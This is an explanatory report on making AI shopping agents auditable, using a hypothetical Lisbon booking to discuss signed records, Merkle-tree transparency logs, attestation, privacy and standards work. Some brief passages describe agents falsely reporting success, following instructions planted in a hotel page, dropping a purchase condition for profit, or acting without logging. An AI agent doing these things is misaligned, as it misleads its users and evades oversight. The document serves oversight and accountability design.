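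The recorder should also be separate from the agent. An agent that writes its own records may leave something out by mistake or because it followed instructions planted in its input, and agents often falsely report success. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records can be useful to its operator, but they don't accept them as proof to a third party. They want a separate auditing service to collect the agent's visible activity, such as its prompts and tool calls, and sign the records with the service's own key.

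They do allow cheaper arrangements, in which the computer that runs the agent also does the recording, or each agent keeps its own store and exchanges records with the agents it deals with. Both require more trust in the operator. *EP Architecture* (2026), another internet draft, similarly argues that a log under an operator's control is not, on its own, portable evidence against that operator. It adds that ordinary logs are enough inside a single trusted organisation. Ana's agent platform can therefore use ordinary logs to fix its own software, but it needs independent records when it has to convince the agency or the airline.

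### Finding the fault in Ana's records

The record of the agency's request to the airline might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "lisbon-7",
  "parent_id": "act-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:03:10Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope": ["book-flight"],
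  "constraints": { "cabin": "any", "max_eur": 400 }
}
```

The structure follows an example in the draft, whose field names are only placeholders. The two constraints are additions for Ana's case. The whole set, all with the trace identifier "lisbon-7", would be:

| Record | Parent | Who wrote it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | None | Ana's app | Ana asks for a refundable economy flight and a hotel, for at most €1,000 |
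| auth-1 | int-1 | The authorization server | Ana's agent may now buy one refundable economy ticket for up to €400 |
| del-1 | auth-1 | Ana's agent platform | Ana's agent asks the agency's agent for that ticket |
| act-1 | del-1 | The agency | The agency receives a request for refundable economy, up to €400 |
| del-2 | act-1 | The agency | The agency's agent asks the airline's agent for any seat up to €400 |
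| act-2 | del-2 | The airline | The airline receives a request for any seat up to €400 |
| act-3 | act-2 | The airline | The airline sells a non-refundable business seat for €390 |

An auditor can start from the ticket and work backwards. The airline sold a seat that met the request it received, so act-3 is consistent with act-2. The airline's account of that request also matches the agency's. But the agency received a request for refundable economy and passed on a request for any seat. No authorization transition record relaxes the condition between those two requests, so the agency's agent made the mistake.

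The method works for a chain of any length. Let *Rᵢ* be the set of purchases that would satisfy the request that party *i* received, and *Sᵢ* the set that would satisfy the request it passed on. The auditor checks that

*Sᵢ* ⊆ *Rᵢ* for every party, and

*Rᵢ*₊₁ = *Sᵢ* for every handover

A party that fails the subset test has widened its instructions, which breaks the rule of attenuation. If the second test fails, either the message changed on the way or one of the two parties has a false record.

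The agency could have made this harder by recording in act-1 that it received a request for any seat. That would contradict del-1, and the two records alone wouldn't show which was false. A signed request would resolve the contradiction, because the agency would have to produce a request for any seat with a valid signature from Ana's agent, and it doesn't have one.

If Ana had approved a wider choice at 12:02, the authorization server would have written another transition record showing the change from economy only to any seat, and no agent would have exceeded its permission. The auditor would also need the interaction record containing the prompt, because a record of her tap on "yes" doesn't show whether the prompt included a notice that the seat might be non-refundable.

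The order of events can be hard to establish from these records because parent identifiers order events only along a single chain. If Ana withdraws her permission while the airline is taking payment, neither event is the parent of the other, so the auditor has to compare clocks at two companies. A gap of two seconds is weak evidence of which event came first if either clock could be wrong by more than that.

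### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Ana may not complain until weeks after the sale, which would give the agency time to rewrite act-1 and del-2. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The recorder computes a hash for each record *rᵢ* that also covers the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

If the agency changes the fourth record, *h*₄ changes, and so does every hash after it. The agency could recompute them all, so someone outside the agency needs a copy of a recent hash, which the altered chain won't reproduce.

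Checking an old record against the latest hash means recomputing every link from that record onwards. For the first record in a log of 1,048,576, this takes 1,048,576 hashes, and the checker needs data about every other customer's records too. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records it looks like this:

```
                root = Hash(x, y)
               /                 \
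      x = Hash(a, b)        y = Hash(c, d)
       /         \           /         \
 a = Hash(r1) b = Hash(r2) c = Hash(r3) d = Hash(r4)
```

Suppose Ana has the record *r*₃ and a root she trusts. The log's operator can prove to her that *r*₃ is in the log by giving her only *d* and *x*.

1. She computes *c* from *r*₃.
2. She computes *y* from *c* and *d*.
3. She computes the root from *x* and *y* and compares it with the one she has.

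She needs one extra hash at each level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A log with *n* records therefore needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes per proof. For a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one more hash. The proof also reveals nothing readable about other customers. Practical systems mark records and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

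A transparency log is an append-only log built this way, so others can detect whether entries are later changed or removed. Browsers already rely on one kind to expose fraudulent website certificates. The operator of a transparency log signs each new root and can provide a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. This proof is similar in size to an inclusion proof.

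A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show Ana the root of one and the agency the root of the other. Each log would pass every test on its own. Ana and the agency would discover the deception only by comparing roots, either directly or through someone who collects roots from many users.

A Merkle proof also can't establish that the log is complete. If act-2 names del-2 as its parent and nobody can produce del-2, the auditor knows that a record is missing. But if a company leaves out the last step or a whole side branch, none of the remaining records refer to a missing one.

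### Authentic records and records that existed

Remote attestation provides evidence about which software was running, and Kühlewind and Birkholz use it to support the claim that a record is authentic. They use a transparency log to show that the record existed when its author claims it did. The agency could cheat in ways that only one of these mechanisms would detect. A deployment can use either, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be.

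| What the agency does | Would attestation reveal it? | Would a transparency log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites del-2 after Ana complains | Not reliably | Yes |
| Runs altered recording software from the start | Yes | No |
| Gives false data to the approved software | No | No |

In the first row, the agency might rerun the approved software on different data and get new, genuine evidence for the new record, but the log would still contain the hash of the original. The log would not help in the second row because it would preserve a false record just as it would a true one. The draft also uses "attestation" broadly enough to include a company's signature on its own record, which shows only who signed, while the second row requires evidence from hardware or an independent verifier.

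Registration also has to happen quickly, because the agency can change a record without leaving a trace until it is registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to register important records before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network permits.

### Measured costs

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that a person is entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on that person's own computer. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to provide this record. It checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and a resource budget, then adds the permitted actions to a Merkle tree.

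On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action, and the program handled about 390 to 450 actions per second. Ana's seven records would take less than a hundredth of a second. To test whether tampering would be detected, Zhang recorded five actions, then edited the third directly in the database. Its hash no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed.

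The proofs are as small as the theory predicts, but PunkGo gets slower at producing them.

| Records in the log | Hashes in a proof | Size of the proof | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19.3 milliseconds |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes | Not measured |

The program loads every hash in the log to make one proof, so the time grows with the size of the log. At the same rate, a proof from a log of 1,048,576 records would take about two seconds. Adding a record also takes longer as the log grows, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 records because filling the log took too long. Zhang considers the speed sufficient for personal use, with hundreds to low thousands of actions a day, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach 100,000 in 100 days. The fault is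 in this early program rather than in Merkle trees, since loading only the hashes a proof needs is a well-known fix.

A more serious weakness is that the log is complete only for the actions that agents submit. PunkGo doesn't carry out actions itself. The agent acts and then submits the result, and PunkGo doesn't check whether the output the agent describes exists. An agent that buys a ticket through an open browser window and doesn't report it would leave no entry.

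PunkGo also keeps no record of actions that it refuses. In one test, five forbidden actions produced no entries, as Zhang intended. Zhang argues that each attempt uses up some of the agent's resource budget, which discourages probing, but the program rejects forbidden actions before deducting anything. Refusals are also among the most useful entries for an auditor. If planted text on a hotel's page made Ana's agent try to book a €900 suite, the blocked attempt might be the first sign that something was wrong. Zhang suggests recording refusals as an option, but it would be better as the default.

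Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can stop the program and rebuild the entire tree. Ana has that control over her own machine, so although the log can protect her from a misbehaving agent, the airline has no reason to trust it unless someone else received its roots at the time. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose.

### Missing records, collusion and motives

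Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened. If the airline keeps no records, Ana's trail ends with the agency's request. In her case this would be enough, because the agency's records contain the mistake. But if the agency claimed to have asked for refundable economy, nobody could tell whether it or the airline was responsible. An auditor can note that evidence is missing, which may count against the airline but doesn't establish what it did. Ana's platform could deal only with sellers that return a signed record. A single platform may lack the bargaining power to insist on this, though a card network might have it.

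The architecture also fails if every operator colludes. Suppose the agency and the airline share the profit from selling people expensive seats, and both record that Ana's agent asked for any seat. Her platform's record would contradict theirs, so the auditor would at least see a conflict. If her platform joined the scheme, all the records would agree. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several transparency logs in case one is compromised, but the companies could register the same false records in all of them.

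The records also exclude the aims of the model behind an agent. They show that the agency's agent dropped the word "refundable", but not why. It may have misread the request, followed planted text, or learned in training that business seats earn the agency more commission. Interaction records can include a model's written reasoning where its developer makes this available, but that is still the agent's own account. Many records would be more informative than a single explanation. If the agent dropped conditions in a few orders out of every hundred, almost always to the agency's profit, carelessness would be an unlikely cause.

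### The privacy cost of linked records

A trail that lets an auditor follow Ana's trip also lets others follow it. A shared trace identifier such as "lisbon-7" lets the airline and the hotel link her bookings, as a shared agent identifier would. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the chain of earlier actors reveals who else took part, and the parent identifiers how the job was divided. They consider the risk real because companies already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts, and attackers use it to study their targets.

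The content is often even more sensitive. Flanagan points out that an agent's activity can reveal which decisions a person was willing to delegate, and wants standards developers to consider who could eventually piece this information together.

The draft suggests several remedies, each of which makes an auditor's work harder in some way.

| Remedy | What it hides | What an auditor then depends on |
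|---|---|---|
| Register only a hash of each conversation | What Ana wrote | Somebody keeping the text |
| Give each service a different identifier | That the airline and hotel share a customer | Somebody keeping the list that connects the identifiers |
| Encrypt the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it | The same link, from everyone but the auditor | Ana's side having chosen the auditor beforehand |
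| Replace the list of earlier actors with a code when a request leaves a company | Who took part earlier | That company decoding it |

Short requests are easy to guess, so the recorder has to mix in random data before hashing them. Encryption also needs fresh randomness for each service. Otherwise the airline and the hotel would receive the same encrypted string, which would identify Ana's trip just as "lisbon-7" did.

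Random data also helps a company honor a customer's right to have her data deleted, even though nobody can edit the log. The company deletes the text and the random data, and the hash left in the log no longer helps anyone work out what she wrote.

Even a bare hash shows that something happened at a particular time. The recorder could hide this by combining an hour's records into a separate tree and registering only its root, but the agency could then alter a record without detection until the hour was up.

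In most of these arrangements, a company keeps the information that connects Ana's records. Her agent platform is the obvious choice for disputes with the agency or the airline, but if she suspects the platform's own agent, the platform could withhold the information or claim to have lost it. Ana should therefore keep her own copy or leave one with someone who has no part in her purchases.

### The proposed standard and the duty to keep logs

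Most of the technical parts needed to audit agents already exist. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) lists existing standards for delegation, attestation, transparency logs and tracing, and identifies the record format as the part that is entirely new. The document is a May 2026 request for a "Birds of a Feather" session, the IETF's format for an initial discussion of a topic. Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft wanted the session to lead to a working group that could write the standard.

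The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, with no reason attached to the decision. A session went ahead at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were to describe how auditing would help individual users, companies that set up cloud services, and people who need to audit audio and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the proposed group's charter followed, and then questions to the room. Flanagan, writing on 1 December, mentions the session but no decision to form a working group. The September draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, so no company has to produce records in this form.

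The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs but doesn't specify a common format. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Booking a holiday isn't among them, so these duties probably don't cover Ana's agent.

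Zhang says the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set that date for most high-risk systems and allowed another year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company should therefore check the Act's current text before relying on Zhang's date.

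Zhang also argues that Article 12 assumes a provider with a central log, which leaves a gap in the records when people run agents on their own computers. Zhang sees such a person as provider, user and overseer at once, and argues that software like PunkGo would let them comply with the Act themselves. The gap is real, but the legal argument is weaker because the Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to someone using it for personal, non-professional purposes. Ana would therefore have no such duty.

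European payment law is more relevant to Ana's dispute. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. But Ana's bank could do this with the log line about the €390 and proof of her approval, neither of which mentions the cabin or the refund terms.

Keeping logs for six months can also be too short for travel. If Ana books a September flight in January and learns at the airport that her ticket is wrong, a company that deletes its logs after six months will have no record of her request. Keeping everyone's requests for years would solve this but considerably reduce privacy. It would be better for Ana to keep signed copies of her own records, with their Merkle proofs, while the transparency log keeps only hashes and old roots. She could then show in September what her agent asked for in January, even if the company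 had deleted its copy.

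## How identity, authority, completion evidence and monitoring depend on one another

Ana's saved records will help her in September only if they all concern the ticket she is arguing about and come from a purchase in which the other safeguards worked. We can see what each safeguard contributes by removing it from a purchase that would otherwise have gone well. Suppose Ana has authorised one refundable economy ticket to Lisbon for up to €400, and her flight sub-agent orders a €380 seat from the booking agency.

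### Removing one mechanism at a time

The identity check fails if a thief copies the sub-agent's private key. The thief uses the key to sign an order for a €380 refundable economy seat in his own name. The order is within Ana's limits, the agency sells a real ticket and signs a genuine receipt, and the records list Ana's sub-agent as the buyer. The limits keep her loss below €400, but all the other evidence counts against her. If the mandate had included the passenger's name, the thief could only have bought a ticket for Ana. A precise permission can therefore partly make up for a weak identity check.

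Next, suppose the agency carefully checks who the agent is but not what Ana allowed it to do, which was only to compare fares. It sells the agent a seat, issues an accurate receipt and keeps complete records. Ana now has a €380 ticket she didn't ask for and may have to pay for it. Without a record of what she allowed, the other evidence is also less useful. Nobody can check whether the ticket is "as agreed", and an auditor can't tell from an accurate account of the sale whether the agent did anything wrong.

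Without completion evidence, the agency can take the €380 and never order the seat. The sub-agent reports that the flight is booked because the agency's website displayed a confirmation. Ana's bank can prove that the right agent made a permitted payment to the right company, and the audit records accurately preserve the sub-agent's false report. Ana finds out at the airport that she has no seat, and a replacement may cost far more than €400. Checking the ticket with the airline on the day of the purchase would have given her time to recover the money.

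Finally, suppose the purchase goes perfectly but nobody keeps records. A few weeks later Ana sees a €380 charge from a company she doesn't recognise and disputes it. The ticket is in her name, but someone else could have bought it with her card. The agency can't produce her mandate or the signed order, so it may lose the money even though it handled the purchase correctly. Sellers therefore have their own reason to keep these records.

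### One hash in four documents

A mandate, an order, a receipt and an audit record can each be genuine and still concern different purchases. To connect them, the parties can write one exact description of the action and put its hash in all four. For Ana's flight, the description might be:

```
{
  "buy": "1 economy seat to Lisbon, fare FLEX",
  "refund": "cash",
  "passenger": "Ana",
  "price_cents": 38000,
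  "payee": "agency-17",
  "nonce": "c81f..."
}
```

Call this description *a* and its hash *h*, and suppose *h* begins with 7be2. The sub-agent puts *h* in the mandate for this exact purchase and in the signed order. The agency puts it in the receipt, next to the ticket number, and in its audit record of the sale. Anyone checking the purchase then tests two things:

*h* in the mandate = *h* in the order = *h* in the receipt = *h* in the record

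*a* ∈ *M*

*M* is the set of purchases that Ana permits. The first test shows that the documents concern the same action, but not that she allowed it. If she approved her limits before the agent found a flight, she couldn't have signed *h*, so the second test compares the description with those limits. The hash omits the ticket number because it doesn't exist yet when the sub-agent places the order.

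Some of these links already exist. AP2 uses hashes to connect its mandates, baskets and receipts. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues describe, an agent can sign a short-lived proof containing a hash of its identity credential and a hash of a transaction token, which covers details such as the amount. One signature then ties the agent, its permission and its request together. Their rules for audit records require only an identifier that groups related events, so two records could share the label "lisbon-7" but describe different tickets.

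Suppose the agency's software replaces the FLEX fare with one that is refundable only as a voucher, at the same price. Ana's bank doesn't notice because the payment is still €380. But the description now contains "voucher" instead of "cash", so the hash in the receipt begins with 41d0. Ana's platform compares it with 7be2 and finds the mismatch moments after the sale, while she can still cancel cheaply. The hashes don't show what changed, so the platform asks the agency for the description behind 41d0 and compares the two descriptions. The sub-agent's signature on the order covers 7be2, which shows that the change happened after the sub-agent signed.

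A dishonest agency could put 7be2 in the receipt and still sell the voucher fare. The hashes would match, but the agency would have signed a statement that it sold Ana a seat refundable in cash. She could check the fare with the airline and use the receipt as evidence against the agency.

Different faults leave different patterns, as the table shows. A is the hash of the purchase described in the mandate, and B is the hash of some other purchase. The fifth row has no mandate, so A is the hash of what the agent ordered.

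| Mandate | Order | Receipt | Audit record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | The documents agree |
| A | B | B | B | The agent ordered something else, and the agency didn't compare the order with the mandate |
| A | A | B | B | The agency sold something else |
| A | A | A | B | The record is wrong, or someone changed it |
| None | A | A | A | A known agent acted without authority |
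| A | A | None | A | Nobody has shown that the seat exists |
| A | A | A | None | The purchase was sound but will be hard to prove |

The thief can use the stolen key to sign both the mandate for the exact purchase and the order. All four hashes then match, as in the first row, so the table has no separate row for this case.

Honest systems can also produce different hashes by writing the same facts differently, such as "380.00" and 38000 cents. The simplest remedy is to pass on the original text unchanged. The agency's order to the airline needs a new hash, because the payee is different and the price may be too. If the agency includes *h* in the description of that order, an auditor can follow the link from Ana's mandate to the airline, and the agency can't later assign the order to another customer. The hotel booking has an unrelated hash, so the airline and the hotel can't use these hashes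 to discover that they share a customer, as they could with a shared trace identifier.

### Whether identity comes first

Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent identity system as a stack of six layers. From bottom to top, they are the identifier, credentials, the process of issuing credentials, authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance run alongside all six. Each layer relies on guarantees from the layers below it, so the other five all depend on the identifier.

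This order makes sense because an authorization server can't give one agent less access than another unless it can tell them apart, and a notice withdrawing permission has to identify whose permission has ended. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also starts with identity. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking both at every critical operation. An operator could then isolate an altered agent and trace its actions. The stolen key also supports putting identity first, because it is the only one of the four failures that leaves every hash intact.

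An agent can have usable authority without an identity. Suppose Ana buys a €400 travel voucher and gives her agent the code. The airline only has to check that the code is genuine and unspent, so the agent can use it without identifying itself. Like any bearer token, the code would also work for a thief, which is a good reason to avoid such permissions for valuable purchases.

Some completion evidence doesn't require trust in the worker. A computer-checked mathematical proof is valid no matter who wrote it. Ana's platform can confirm a ticket with the airline without identifying the agent that bought it, though it must verify the airline's identity.

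The lower layers can also depend on the higher ones. In Kasselman and colleagues' own scheme, a platform can refuse to renew an agent's credential if monitoring shows that someone has taken over the agent, so its ability to prove its identity depends on monitoring. *AI Identity* goes further and defines an agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what someone declares it to be and what others observe it doing. On that definition, identity can't be established before monitoring begins.

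The stack does not include completion evidence. Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as working until it meets a stopping condition that the language model or the agent's own logic determines, so the agent decides when it has finished. They list seven things that audit events must record, including the requested action and the authorization decision, but not the result. An agency could keep every required record without recording whether the airline had issued Ana's ticket.

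The four questions do all depend on identifying someone, but often that someone isn't the agent.

| Question | Whose identity matters most |
|---|---|
| Whom does the agent act for? | The agent's, and that of whoever vouches for it |
| May it do this? | The person or company that gave permission |
| Did it do the task? | The party confirming the result, or nobody if the customer can check it herself |
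| What happened? | Whoever wrote the records, and the agent's if it was at fault |

The ladder is therefore a sensible order for building a system inside one company, where the same operator issues all the identifiers. For a purchase between strangers, following it can misdirect effort. Ana, for example, would gain more from a receipt signed by the airline than from a second proof of her sub-agent's identity.

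### How public bodies combine the four

Booth and colleagues' February concept paper for NIST proposes five areas of work: identification, authorization, delegation, logging, and tracking where an agent's instructions and data come from. The question that comes closest to joining the mechanisms is how to prevent anyone from denying an agent's action and how to connect that action to human authorization. A good answer would show that Ana approved the purchase and that her agent made it, but none of the paper's questions is about how to establish that the airline issued the ticket.

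The standards under consideration have a similar focus. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, they include the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which automates creating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes. The missing question matters less in the project's three proposed settings (office work, security analysis and software development within an organisation) because a company can often check its own database to see whether an agent has finished a job. Ana has no such access to the agency's systems.

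NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project. According to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), the centre has published a summary of the comments on its resource hub. It now reviews feedback on a rolling basis and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

In its August post, NIST warns against five practices, all of which concern identity or authority: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a person's local account and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST considers consumer agents a harder problem because a business has little control over their identity and may mistake them for people. The FIDO Alliance is working on tying an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

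In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which are directly relevant to the theft of Ana's credentials. The August post had promised a follow-up on identity and authorization principles, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) addressed that subject in October. The topic announced in August did not include completion evidence.

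An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a broader consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that includes ten principles for managing agents. The principle of traceable identity calls for establishing which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation, so it combines identity with authority and part of monitoring. Model developers would report important changes, such as additional training, so that others could check the agent again. An airline could then find out when a new model had kept the spending limit given to the old one.

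The same principle calls for non-transferable credentials with a defined scope and expiry time. A strict reading would rule out macaroons, which let an agent narrow its credential and hand it to a sub-agent. A separate principle on auditability makes whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software coordinating the agents, responsible for keeping records consistent across companies. But in the Lisbon trip, nobody runs such a layer across Ana's platform, the agency and the airline. A shared action hash would let each of them keep its own records and still link them to the others' later.

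| | Identity | Authority | Completion evidence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's February concept paper | How to identify and authenticate agents within an organisation | How to delegate access and limit it | No question about it | How to keep tamper-proof logs and link actions to human approval |
| NIST's August post | A separate identifier for each agent | Narrow, short-lived permissions | Not covered | Accountability, but no audit format |
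| The Singapore principles | Traceable identifiers and rechecks after major changes | Part of traceable identity, plus a principle on least privilege | No separate principle; developers log outcomes | Audit trails, checks during operation and human oversight |

China is putting more emphasis on central registration. Its internet regulator's 2026 guide on agents calls for a platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. This could help the airline decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent, but a compliance certificate can't show that the agent later bought the right ticket.

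These bodies could fill much of the gap by adding two fields to every audit record of a binding action, one for the result and one for who confirmed it. For Ana's flight, these would be a ticket number and the airline's signature. If the second field contained only the sub-agent's name, she would know she still had to check.

### How widely these mechanisms are in use

Independent figures are scarce and mostly concern identity. The 2025 AI Agent Index, for example, found that one of 30 agents signed its requests. For completion evidence, Ethereum's validation registry has no confirmed deployment, but that is weak evidence about ordinary sellers, who may issue receipts without a blockchain. Comparable counts for mandates or linked audit records are harder to find.

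*AI Identity* reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and that 45.6% use shared API keys. These figures match a survey published by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and their access to other systems, and so benefits if readers conclude that most organisations manage agents badly. The respondents were also describing their own practices. *AI Identity* presents the two percentages as parts of one total, with the remaining organisations letting agents use people's credentials. The remainder would be 32.5%, but only if both figures come from the same question. The survey is reasonable evidence that separate identities were uncommon among the respondents, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

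*AI Identity* also rates ten standards, regulations and guidelines by how ready they are for agents. Only the workload identity systems, WIMSE and SPIFFE, get the top rating of "available". OAuth gets "partial" because it handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement from April 2026 and don't cover completion evidence.

The US government has a similar gap. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that it had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

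Researchers could get a better measure by making a few hundred purchases through different agents and requesting the mandate, order, receipt and audit record for each. The share of purchases for which the hashes in all four records match would show how often the mechanisms work together. Researchers would have to test for stolen keys separately, because a purchase made with a stolen key could also have matching hashes.
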